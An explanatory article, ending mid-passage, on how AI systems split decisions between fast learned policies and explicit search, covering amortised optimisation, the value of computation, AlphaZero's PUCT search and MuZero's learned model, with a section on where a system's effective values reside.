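# How learned systems divide decisions between fast policies and explicit search

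## Two ways to reach a decision, and where values could sit

A trained AI system can reach a decision in two ways. It can immediately take the action its network proposes, based on past training, or it can spend more computation before acting to work out where several actions would lead and compare the results. Game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models commonly do some of each, in proportions that vary between systems and sometimes between decisions. The mix affects speed and skill. It also makes it harder to say which outcomes a system favours, because the part that answers immediately and the part that looks ahead may favour different ones.

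Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, point out that people sometimes plan a new route to work when roadworks block the usual one, and sometimes follow the old route anyway. A driver acting from habit has stored only that turning left at a certain junction is good. A driver who plans has stored that turning left leads to Cedar Street and that Cedar Street is the fastest way to work. On most mornings both turn left. If the radio reports a closure on Cedar Street, the planning driver can correct the second belief and choose another route before reaching the junction. The habitual driver will keep turning left until some bad mornings have weakened the stored judgment that left is good.

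A fast policy is a learned mapping from situation to action, computed in one pass. Explicit search is computation that generates and compares possible actions or lines of reasoning at the time of the decision. Planning done earlier doesn't count. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes decision-time planning from background planning, in which an agent uses its model of the world to improve itself between interactions with the real world. For example, someone who studies a map on Sunday is planning in the background, and when they drive the route by habit during the week, they are using a fast policy.

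In AI systems the fast policy is usually a neural network, a large arrangement of simple arithmetic units whose connection strengths training adjusts until inputs produce the desired outputs. Many such networks learn by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its choices so as to collect more reward over the long run. Morris and Cushman give the two drivers' procedures as reinforcement-learning formulas. Let Q(s, a) be the value of action a in situation s. The planner computes it afresh:

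Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + max Q(s′, a′)]

The sum runs over the situations s′ that might follow, T is the believed probability of each, R is the reward for arriving there, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The habit-learner keeps a stored number instead and, after each trip, moves it a fraction α of the way towards what the trip delivered:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

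The planner uses the reward function R when it chooses, whereas the habit-learner uses the reward r during learning and then chooses using only the stored number.

### Amortised and direct optimisation

In 2022 the AI researcher Beren Millidge described the contrast more generally as one between direct and amortised optimisation. According to the forum post *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, which summarises his account, a direct optimiser works out a response to each input when it arrives, by searching for the action that does best on some objective. An amortised optimiser uses a collection of inputs and successful solutions to learn a function, then evaluates that function on new inputs.

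To amortise a cost is to spread it out. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) traces the computing sense of the word to statistical inference. Researchers in that field, including Gershman and Goodman (2014) in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, used it for the reuse of past inferences. Gershman and Goodman give the example of an image of a dalmatian that most people find very hard to make out at first. Once people have found the dog, they recognise it instantly on every later view, so the visual system evidently does not repeat the original work.

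Amos states the general problem as finding, for each context x, the solution y that minimises an objective f(y; x). For a robot, x might be the positions and speeds of its joints, y the forces to apply, and f the penalty for applying them. A direct method searches over y again for every new x. An amortised model predicts the answer from x in one go, which can be much faster. In one of Amos's examples, a trained network solved a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

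Amos calls a model fully amortised if it doesn't use the objective f after training, and semi-amortised if it does. This difference in computation also matters for values, because if what counts as a good outcome changes, a fully amortised model will keep giving the same answers until someone retrains it.

Millidge's account also implies that, with unlimited computation, a direct optimiser would find the best action for its objective, while an amortised one would find the best description of its training data. A direct optimiser can therefore act very differently from how it acted before, while an amortised one stays within what its network can generalise. Two replies to the forum post give reasons to doubt the claim about amortised systems. One objected that a network can learn a search procedure from data and run it internally, so a system trained as a fast policy could contain a direct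 optimiser. Another noted that an amortised policy can resemble a direct optimiser throughout training and then diverge arbitrarily on unfamiliar inputs.

Most practical systems that use search combine it with a fast policy, because each makes up for what the other lacks. Unguided search becomes unmanageable when there are many possible actions and their consequences unfold over many steps. A learned policy can identify which actions to search first, and a learned estimate of value can be used to judge a line without following it to the end. Search in turn produces better decisions for the policy to learn from. Training the policy to reproduce the search's choices is called distillation of search.

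*Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (Goh, Yang and Luan, 2026) describes a robot-control system in which all the parts are easy to see. The system builds on TD-MPC2, a planner that samples hundreds of candidate action sequences and simulates each one in a learned model of the world. TD-MPC2 scores each sequence by adding the predicted rewards to a learned estimate of the rewards after the last simulated step. The evaluator is whatever scores the positions or outcomes a search reaches, whether a learned function or a fixed rule. Some of the candidate sequences come from a policy prior, which is a fast policy's action probabilities when used to guide a search.

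Goh and colleagues then trained a small network to imitate the planner, and added a gate that measures how far the current situation lies from those the small network normally visits. Below a threshold the small network acts, and above it the planner runs. The gate is an arbiter, the part of a system that determines how much a decision rests on the fast policy and how much on search. (The determining is called arbitration, and in some systems a fixed rule does it.)

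Across 103 simulated tasks, the arrangement ran up to about four times faster than constant planning. The benefit of search varied a good deal between sets of tasks. On DMControl, a suite of movement tasks, the planner scored 820 on average and the small network 623, but the network took about a seventeenth of the planner's time per step. One setting of the gate scored 823 in less than half the planner's time. On the object-handling tasks of Meta-World, the small network alone succeeded 87 per cent of the time and the planner 84 per cent, so search at decision time did not improve the success rate there, although the small network had learned from examples produced by search. On ManiSkill2, another set of manipulation tasks, the small network succeeded 19 per cent of the time and the planner 65 per cent, with very wide margins of error.

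### When thinking is worth its cost

An arbiter needs a way to decide when to search. The classic proposal treats a step of thinking as an action with its own value, called the value of computation. This is the expected value of the best action after thinking, minus the value of the best action now, minus a penalty for the thinking. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the proposal to Matheson and to I. J. Good, who arrived at it independently in 1968. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, turned it into a working game program.

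Suppose action A is certain to be worth 0.6, action B is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, and thinking would reveal which. Without thinking, A is the better choice because B's expected value is only 0.5. With thinking, the system chooses B if it is worth 1 and A otherwise, so the expected value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. Thinking raises the expected value by 0.2, so it is worthwhile if the time and computation it uses are worth less than 0.2.

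The value of further thinking depends on the stakes as well as the uncertainty. If A were certain to be worth 0.9, the same discovery about B would raise the expected result only from 0.9 to 0.95. If B were worth either 0.5 or 0, finding out which would resolve all the uncertainty but would be worthless, because A is better either way. Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, uses this last point to discard whole branches of a game, because a position is irrelevant if no change in its estimated value could alter which move looks best. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, shows that in some problems, always choosing the most informative computation captures an arbitrarily small fraction of the available value.

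The resulting procedure repeatedly runs the computation with the highest net value, and acts once no computation has a positive net value. Russell tested a version of it on the board game Othello, against a standard six-level search that used the same evaluator. It won six of eight games and examined about 76,000 positions, compared with its opponent's 4.6 million. Eight games is a small sample, but luck is unlikely to explain a sixtyfold reduction in positions examined.

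Calculating the value of computation exactly is generally as hard as the original problem, as Tuisov notes, because the worth of one step depends on all the steps that might follow. The usual shortcut is to judge each step as if it were the last. Russell and Wefald showed that this assumption fails in general, and Hay and colleagues found that it tends to end computation too early. If learning the truth about B in the example above took two steps, each with a penalty of 0.05, the two together would gain 0.2 for a total penalty of 0.1. But the first step alone would change nothing, so it would look like a pure loss. Hay and colleagues also proved that, under the best policy, the average number of steps cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by the penalty per step. In the example, perfect information is worth 0.2, so with a penalty of 0.01 per step the average cannot exceed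 twenty.

Few arbiters compute anything like this. The gate that Goh and colleagues built responds to unfamiliarity instead. It starts the planner in an unfamiliar situation even if every action leads to the same place, and does not start it in a familiar one even if the small network is wrong. *When to Plan* (2026) describes an arbiter trained by reinforcement learning to choose between a reactive policy and a slower planner, using a measure of uncertainty. The arbiter reached its goals sooner than systems that always reacted or always planned, and relied more on the reactive policy as that policy improved.

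### Effective values and their three possible locations

The value of computation depends partly on what outcomes are worth, so any arbiter that approximates it relies on a ranking of outcomes. The evaluator relies on one too, and so does the fast policy, though only in the weaker sense that rewards or examples shaped it. A system built from such parts might hold several rankings, and it is not obvious which of them counts as the system's own.

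A system's effective values are the ranking of outcomes that best predicts what it does, including in changed circumstances. The system need not represent that ranking internally. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) similarly scores a policy against a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) by how well the function predicts the policy's behaviour. The measure allows for every level of competence, so a policy that pursues cheese clumsily still counts as pursuing it. The definition includes changed circumstances because many rankings can fit ordinary conduct equally well, as with the two drivers, whose behaviour is indistinguishable until Cedar Street closes.

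Asking a system what it prefers is a poor substitute for observing what it chooses. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reviews research finding that language models' stated preferences often differ from their choices, and *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) cites further cases of models endorsing one position and acting on another. For this reason, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had twenty models choose between tasks and then made them do the tasks they chose.

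The driver example shows how effective values might sit in the fast policy, the evaluator, or the arbiter. Suppose the driver's habit reflects only travel time, but when planning, the driver counts passing a primary school as ten extra minutes. Cedar Street takes 20 minutes and passes the school, while the ring road takes 25 and doesn't. The driver takes Cedar Street out of habit but chooses the ring road when planning, because the school raises Cedar Street's total to 30. If the driver hardly ever plans, the fast policy's ranking predicts the route, and the school has almost no effect. If the driver always plans, the evaluator's ranking predicts it. If the driver plans only when the radio reports a delay, the school affects the route only on those days, a pattern that depends on the arbiter.

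The location of the values matters because, when the parts rank outcomes differently, a system's behavior changes with its search budget, which is the number of simulations, steps or reasoning tokens (the word fragments in which language models write) allowed for one decision. The change can be abrupt. A short search guided by habit may consider only variations on Cedar Street, so the penalty for the school doesn't affect the choice, while a slightly longer search may reach the ring road and reverse it. Test results at one budget therefore may not hold at another. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* describes a human counterpart, a smoker who resolves to quit after a diagnosis of lung disease but finds it hard to resist at the sight of a packet, because the stored value of smoking hasn't changed with the goal.

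How much the parts can disagree depends on how they were trained. In the system of Goh and colleagues, the small network imitates the planner, and the policy prior learned to maximise the evaluator's long-run estimate, which itself predicts the reward from following the policy prior. Disagreement there should come mostly from imperfect copying and unfamiliar situations. A system whose fast policy learned by copying people and whose evaluator learned from rewards has no such links to keep its parts in agreement.

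A system that acts differently when its planning budget changes may still rank outcomes the same way. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) separates how an agent values outcomes from how it evaluates actions, and points out that a change in planning can alter how the agent evaluates actions while its values stay fixed. For example, a driver who cares only about time may switch to the ring road after some thought because they foresee a traffic jam, not because their values have changed.

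Researchers disagree about which part should hold a system's values, and they have several ways to find out which part does. In a revaluation test, they change what an outcome is worth and check whether the system's behaviour changes before it has any new experience of that outcome. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal activations, the numbers its units produce while processing an input. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses similar access to read a utility signal directly from models' internals instead of reconstructing it from their choices. But a network may contain a readable ranking that doesn't affect its behaviour. Researchers can test whether a representation causes behaviour by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations.

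## AlphaZero: tree search steered by a learned policy

In 2018, AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, achieved state-of-the-art results at Go, chess and shogi with a single algorithm. It searches before every move, and a neural network's move probabilities guide the search. The method first appeared in the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill, Altché and colleagues, 2020) points out that the two programs share a search algorithm. An earlier program, AlphaGo, had first learned from human games and beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero started with random play and learned only from games against itself.

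The network takes a board position and produces two outputs. The first is a probability for each possible move, which serves as the policy prior. The second, which serves as the evaluator, is a number between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win) that estimates the result for the player to move.

### One simulation

The search is a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible move sequences one simulation at a time. The current position is the root of the tree, and each branch is a move. In its training games, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. For every move a from every position s in the tree, the search stores the prior P(s, a), the visit count N(s, a), and the average value Q(s, a) found beyond that move.

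A simulation begins at the root and selects the move with the highest score:

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √(total visits to all moves from s) / (1 + N(s, a))

This is the PUCT rule. Q is higher for moves that have turned out well so far. The rest is a bonus, which is larger for moves with a high prior and shrinks as the search visits that move. While the search visits other moves, the square root makes the bonus grow slowly. The constant c scales the bonus.

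The simulation plays the selected move, applies the rule again in the new position, and repeats this until it reaches a position outside the tree. The search adds that position to the tree (expansion) and runs the network on it once (evaluation). The network's probabilities become the priors for the moves available there, and the search passes the network's value estimate back up the path. If the game has ended there, the search uses the actual result instead of the estimate.

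On the way back up the tree (backup), every move on the path gains one visit, and its Q becomes the average of all the values found through it so far. For example, if a move had three visits averaging 0.2 and the new value is 0.6, its Q rises to 0.3. The value changes sign at each step because a position that is good for one player is bad for the other. When the simulations run out, the program plays the root move with the most visits if it is aiming for its strongest play.

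A plain average works because the search increasingly favours good continuations, so one terrible continuation drags down a good move less and less. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) illustrates this with a small one-player game. Moving left ends the game with a score of 1. Moving right leads to a second choice, between −3 and 2. If the search tried both second moves equally often, moving right would average −0.5 and look worse than moving left. But the PUCT rule sends more and more simulations to the second move worth 2, so the average for moving right climbs towards 2.

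The prior matters most early in a search. Suppose a position has two moves, the first with a prior of 0.9 and a value of 0.5, the second with a prior of 0.1 and a value of 0.6, and that c is 1. AlphaGo Zero starts every unvisited move with a Q of 0, so the second move's score is at first just its bonus. If the search begins with the first move, it will visit that move 41 times before the second move's bonus, 0.1 × √41 = 0.64, exceeds the first move's score. A search of 40 simulations would therefore never try the second move, even though it is better. In a longer search, a single visit raises the second move's Q to 0.6 and its score to 0.92, and the search then favours it.

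During training, AlphaGo Zero mixes random noise into the priors at the root, giving the noise a quarter of the total weight, so that any move might be tried.

### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero generates its own training data by playing both sides of a game. For each position it records the share of the visits that went to each move, π(a), and later the result of the game, z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then adjusts the network's probabilities p and value estimate v to reduce

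(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

along with a small penalty on large connection strengths. The first term pushes the evaluator's estimate towards the result. The second pushes the network's probabilities towards the visit shares, so the network learns to propose in one pass what the search needed 1,600 simulations to find. This is distillation of search. The improved network guides the searches in the next round of games, and those searches provide better targets. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe each round as a small improvement in both the program and the quality of its games.

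The evaluator can be trained on other targets. *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025), for example, uses an n-step return, which adds the rewards from the next few steps to an estimate of the rewards after that.

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, independently developed the same loop and called it expert iteration. The search is the expert, and the network is an apprentice that learns to imitate it. They used Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. First they trained a network on the results of an unguided search with 10,000 simulations per move. The network eventually won 87 of 162 games against that search without searching itself. They then used the network's probabilities to guide the search, and the guided version won 97 per cent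 of its games against the unguided one. Guidance halved the speed of the search, but doubling the number of unguided simulations produced a win rate of only 56 per cent, so guidance was clearly the better use of computing time.

They also compared two ways of training the apprentice. One network learned only which move the search had chosen, and the other learned the share of search visits each move received. They predicted the chosen move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0 and 47.7 per cent, but the network trained on visit shares was about 50 points stronger on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75 per cent of games. When two moves are nearly as good as each other, the search divides its visits between them, so training penalises the network little for confusing them, and the network can be more accurate where the choice matters.

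Search and training can partly substitute for each other. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero models on Hex and varied how much they searched during play. On a nine-by-nine board, each tenfold increase in training computation made up for about a fifteenfold cut in search during play, until there was no search left to cut. Jones had thought of computation during play as much less demanding than computation in training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. On reflection, Jones thought the key distinction was that search during play has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve choices across all positions.

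Visit shares measure how often the search tried each action, which is a poor guide to the action's value when the search is short. *Combining Q-Learning and Search with Amortized Value Estimates* (Hamrick, Bapst and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a task called Tightrope, a chain of 11 states with 100 actions in each. In the hardest version, 95 of those actions end the attempt. A short search mostly tries bad actions, and training the network on the visit counts then makes it more likely to propose them. With ten simulations per decision, an AlphaZero-style learner performed poorly, while the paper's own method, which trains the network on the Q values from the search, was much more reliable. In a simpler version without neural networks, both methods succeeded when given enough simulations.

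### Visit counts as a compromise between prior and value

PUCT came from trial and error, and for some years it had no full theoretical justification. Grill and colleagues supplied one by showing that the visit shares approximate the solution to a definite optimisation problem. The problem is to find weights y(a), adding up to one, that maximise

Σ y(a) Q(a) − λ × Σ P(a) log [P(a) / y(a)]

The first sum is the average value of a move chosen according to the weights. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the weights equal the prior, and it grows without limit as the weight of any move with a positive prior approaches zero. The best weights therefore maximise value minus a penalty for leaving the prior, and they have a simple form:

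weight of a = λ × P(a) / (α − Q(a))

Here α is the number, greater than every Q, that makes the weights add up to one. The size of the penalty, λ, equals c × √N / (number of moves + N), where N is the total number of visits, so it shrinks roughly as 1/√N.

The same two moves have priors of 0.9 and 0.1 and Q values fixed at 0.5 and 0.6, and c is 1. At about 100 visits, λ is 0.1 and the weights are 0.68 for the first move and 0.32 for the second. At about 10,000 visits, λ is 0.01 and the weights are 0.09 and 0.91. The weights are equal at about 256 visits. If the Q values differed by only 0.05, the weights would be equal at about 1,024 visits, because halving the difference in value quadruples the number of visits needed.

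The PUCT rule can be rewritten as Q plus λ times the ratio of a move's prior to its visit share, which is the slope of the objective as the move's visits increase. Each simulation therefore goes to the move that improves the objective fastest. Frankston and Howard add that at the best weights every move has essentially the same PUCT score. In the example, 68 visits to the first move give it a score of 0.5 + 0.9 × 10/69, and 32 visits to the second give it 0.6 + 0.1 × 10/33. Both come to 0.63, which is also the value of α.

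If the best weights stayed constant during the search, each move's share of the visits would differ from its best weight by at most (number of moves − 1) / (number of moves + N), where N is the number of visits. This limit is about 0.01 for two moves and 100 visits, and about 0.18 for the 362 possible moves on an empty Go board and 1,600 visits. In a real search, the best weights shift as new evaluations arrive.

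AlphaZero thus balances its policy against search with a fixed formula, and the balance shifts with the search budget. It never estimates the value of computation, so for the same number of visits and moves, λ is identical in a position where every move wins and in one where a single wrong move loses. In *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) also argue that the rule behind PUCT suits a different problem, in which every trial brings its own gain or loss, as when a gambler tries out slot machines. At the root of a search, a bad trial wastes only computation, and only the move the program finally plays matters.

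In *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Weichart (2025) worked backwards through Grill and colleagues' argument to derive new selection rules that account for how much the values found beyond each move vary. These rules matched or outperformed the corresponding standard rules on a range of benchmarks.

The search applies the formula separately at every position in the tree, and it visits positions further ahead less often. It may visit the root 10,000 times but a position several moves later only 100 times. By then the prior has lost most of its direct influence at the root, but it still largely determines which moves the search tries at the later position. The search averages the results of those moves into the root's Q values, so even in a long search those values depend partly on the prior.

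### Computing the compromise directly

Since the best weights have an exact formula, a program can calculate them instead of approximating them with visits. Grill and colleagues tried this on the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, using a smaller version of MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that searches inside a learned model. With only five simulations per move, the exact weights produced much higher scores, mainly because they made a better training target than visit shares, which five visits can only express in steps of a fifth. With 50 simulations, the improvement was small and came mostly from using the exact weights to select moves inside the search.

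Frankston and Howard went further in January 2026 with RMCTS, which uses the exact weights throughout the tree. At each position, the program uses one of the simulations allotted to that position to evaluate it and divides the rest among its moves in proportion to the prior. The program then works back from the ends of the tree to the root, computing weights and average values at each position. Because the values it finds do not affect the shape of the tree, it can evaluate all the positions at one depth together, which suits the graphics processors that run neural networks.

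RMCTS searched one Othello position with 1,024 simulations in 8.9 milliseconds, compared with 390 milliseconds for the standard method. In training, RMCTS was only about three times as fast, because the standard method can also group evaluations from many games. It produced networks of the same quality in roughly a third of the time.

The drawback is that the prior alone determines how RMCTS allocates simulations, so it cannot shift them toward a move that turns out well. The values affect only the weights it calculates. In the two-move example, RMCTS would give the second move only about 10 of 100 simulations but would still assign it a weight of 0.32. In 64 games of Othello with 256 simulations per move on each side, RMCTS lost by an average of four discs. With 512 simulations against 256, it won by an average of seven and still took only 178 milliseconds per game, compared with 2.3 seconds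 for its opponent.

### How much search added to AlphaGo Zero

Silver and colleagues measured how much search contributed to AlphaGo Zero by entering its network in a tournament without search. The network played its most probable move each turn and earned an Elo rating of 3,055, while the full program, with five seconds of search per move, reached 5,185. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, although no practical match could test that.

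The network on its own was still a strong player by the standards of the time. Its rating was close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 using search and 176 graphics processors. The rating gap does not measure what search contributed during training, when the network learned its moves from search. These are historical figures for one Go program, not a limit on how well a network can play in a single pass. Leela Chess Zero and other chess networks can also play without search.

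### What each part contributes to values

The rules of Go define winning, and AlphaGo Zero uses them to generate the positions in its search and to score finished games. The score is always 1 or −1, so a win by half a point counts the same as a win by fifty. The designers still had to choose a scoring system, because human scoring rules for Go are not well defined if play stops before the players have settled their boundaries. The program trained under Tromp–Taylor scoring, which is more precise, and then played its tournament games under Chinese rules.

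The evaluator estimates the chance of winning from positions where the game is not over. To isolate its contribution, Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, kept AlphaZero's prior and search but replaced the evaluator with one trained without tree search. For each training position, the program looked one move ahead and used the value of the best resulting position as its target. In Connect Four and seven-by-seven Hex, for which perfect players exist, the swap reduced errors at every search budget. It also strengthened an independently trained program at Othello and nine-by-nine Go.

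The new evaluator could replace much of the search. Looking only one move ahead, it needed at most 7 evaluations per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex, while AlphaZero used 512. Against AlphaZero, it scored −0.09 in Connect Four and 0.38 in Hex, on a scale from −1 (losing every game) to 1 (winning every game). But in Othello and Go, one-move lookahead lost to a program that searched. Boige and colleagues suggest that search may matter more for directing computation during play than for learning good values. They did not test chess or full-sized Go.

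The prior guides which moves a search examines, so in a short search it can determine the move played. Danihelka and colleagues give an example with three moves worth 0, 0 and 1, to which the prior gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A program that examines only the two most probable moves and plays the better one will always score 0, even if it evaluates them perfectly. Sampling a move from the prior without any search would score 0.2 on average. To fix this, they choose the moves to examine partly at random and reuse the same random numbers in the final choice. If the evaluations are correct, the resulting move is on average at least as good as one drawn from the prior.

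The prior and the evaluator can therefore favour different moves, and the search budget affects which of them determines the move played. But both learned from games scored by the same rules. When the program chooses one move after 100 visits and another after 10,000, it is most likely because the longer search gives a better estimate of which move wins. Allowing for mistakes, a ranking of outcomes that puts winning above losing predicts its play at both budgets.

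Suppose someone reversed the scoring after training, so that the side with less territory won. Near the end of a game, many simulations would reach finished positions and receive the new scores, so the search would begin to favour moves that win under the new rules. In the opening, the simulations would stop long before the end, and the program would keep playing for territory because its evaluator and prior would still reflect the old rules. More search would not correct this unless it reached the end of the game; otherwise, someone would have to retrain the network.

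## MuZero: search inside a model that the system learned

AlphaZero needs the rules of its game to search. It uses them to list the legal moves in each position, work out where each move leads, and recognise when a game has ended. For many real problems, such as controlling a robot, nobody can supply rules this exact. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learns a model from experience to use in place of the rules, and searches inside that model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reports that MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi. It also reports that MuZero beat R2D2, the previous best program for Atari video games, which does no planning, in 42 of 57 games.

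### Three learned functions

MuZero's network has three parts. The representation function h turns recent observations, such as board positions or screen images, into a hidden state, which is a set of numbers standing for the current situation. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function f takes a hidden state and produces action probabilities p and a value estimate v, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position:

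s⁰ = h(observations)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The search grows its tree much as AlphaZero's does, using a version of the PUCT rule, but each new position in the tree is a hidden state computed by g. Since Atari games give points during play, the search adds the predicted rewards along a path to the value estimate at its end, giving later rewards slightly less weight.

MuZero checks which moves are legal only at the root. Deeper in the tree, it may try illegal moves or continue after the game is over. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju et al., 2024) shows a search tree from Gomoku, a game in which the first player to get five stones in a row wins. In one branch, White completes a row after Black has already won. White's row correctly has no effect on the value estimate, and such estimates stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of a game.

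To train the network, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, computes the hidden state at its start, and runs the dynamics function through the actions that followed, usually for five steps. At each step it adjusts all three functions together to reduce

(error in reward) + (error in value) + (error in policy)

plus a small penalty on large connection strengths. The reward target is the reward actually received. The policy target is the search's visit shares at that point in the recording. The value target is the final result in board games. In Atari it is the sum of the next few rewards and the search's own value estimate after them. Nothing in this training requires the hidden state to resemble the real board or screen. The model only has to predict the same rewards and values as the real environment, an aim that researchers call value equivalence.

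In Go, search worked as well with the learned model as with the real rules. MuZero matched AlphaZero even with ten seconds of search per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. In Atari, its scores stopped improving at around 100 simulations, and it already played well with one simulation, which means following the fast policy alone.

### What planning contributes in training and in play

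MuZero uses search for three purposes: to produce visit shares that serve as training targets for the policy, to choose moves in training games, which affects the data the system collects, and to choose moves when the trained system plays. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated these purposes by training versions of MuZero that used search for only some of them.

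The experiments used eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero; Minipacman, a toy version of Ms. Pacman with generated mazes; Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets; Go on a nine-by-nine board; and three simulated control tasks, which are swinging up a double pendulum (Acrobot), making a cheetah run, and making a humanoid stand. Scores are scaled so that an untrained network gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100.

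A version that looked only one step ahead for its targets, and otherwise acted from its policy, had a median score of 46.7. Deep search for the targets alone raised this to 68.5, and deep search for data collection alone raised it to 66.7. With both, the median was 90.3, so search during play accounted for only the last ten points or so. The individual tasks varied much more than the medians suggest. None of the versions in this table searched when tested:

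| Task | Search for targets only | Search for data only | Search for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| 9×9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |

In six of the tasks, a policy that had learned from search scored between 88 and 100 without searching. The exceptions were Go and Acrobot. The Go network won 72 per cent of its games against Pachi, a program of strong amateur standard, when it searched, but only 40 per cent without search. In Acrobot, using search only to supply training targets was useless, partly because the model was poor. The agent began to earn some reward this way when Hamrick and colleagues also trained the model to predict future observations. In Sokoban,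 the policy learned nothing unless search supplied its targets.

Deep search was often unnecessary for learning. The researchers limited the search to one, two, three or five steps during training, then tested the resulting policy without search. The limit made little difference in most tasks. Deeper search improved results in Acrobot, Ms. Pacman, Sokoban and Go, although two steps were enough for reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. In Minipacman, deeper search made results worse. Running more simulations during training generally helped, but in many tasks too many reduced performance.

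*OptionZero* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation needed to search deeper by letting MuZero's search take several actions in a single step when the policy strongly favours them. The program joins the most likely actions into a sequence for as long as their combined probability stays above one half. If each has a probability of 0.8, it joins three (0.51) but not four (0.41). Across 26 Atari games, the mean score was 1,054 per cent of the human level with sequences of up to three actions and 1,026 per cent with up to six, compared with 923 per cent for MuZero. The sequences changed training as well as play, so greater depth may not explain the whole gain. The extra depth also lies along paths that the fast policy already prefers.

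### Planning in unfamiliar conditions

In several tests, Hamrick and colleagues found that planning brought only modest benefits in new situations, where people often expect it to help most because habits are least reliable. They first gave trained agents up to 625 simulations per decision on every task except Go, compared with 10 to 50 during training. At 625, the median score was 4.7 points lower than at the normal budget. When they replaced the learned model with the real game, extra search typically raised scores by about 2 points. Ms. Pacman's score more than doubled, but the real game gave the search information that a player cannot see, such as when the ghosts would become dangerous again.

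They also trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Searching in the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which scores fell sharply. Searching in the real game helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but scores still levelled off far below what training on the new kind of maze would have achieved.

Finally, they replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, which ignores the prior and tries every action at one depth before going deeper. Scores fell sharply, even when the search used the real game. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each one and choose whichever the evaluator scores highest. This performed much worse than following the policy. The predicted positions were correct, so the fault probably lay with the evaluator, which had been trained on few positions that the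 policy avoids.

### Testing the model on policies it had not learned from

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play Breakout, the Atari game of knocking out bricks with a ball. They then compared the total reward the learned model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total the real environment gave.

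The errors for the agent's own behaviour were close to zero over short sequences but grew with length, even within the five or ten steps covered in training. The model was therefore not fully value-equivalent even for the policy that produced its training data.

Next, the researchers took every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games, and ranked them by how likely the agent was to choose them. In all three games, the model made larger errors on less likely sequences. Many of those sequences are bad, so a further test used only policies that the agents had followed. The researchers saved each agent at several stages of training and used the model from one stage to evaluate the policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models were very inaccurate for the better policies that came later.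 This limits planning, because a search will not choose an improvement that its model does not predict. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for different policies to earn different rewards.

He and colleagues then ran tree searches in both the learned model and the true one, comparing the learned prior in each with a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability. They removed the evaluator to isolate the model's contribution, so the search played random actions up to a fixed limit and added up the rewards.

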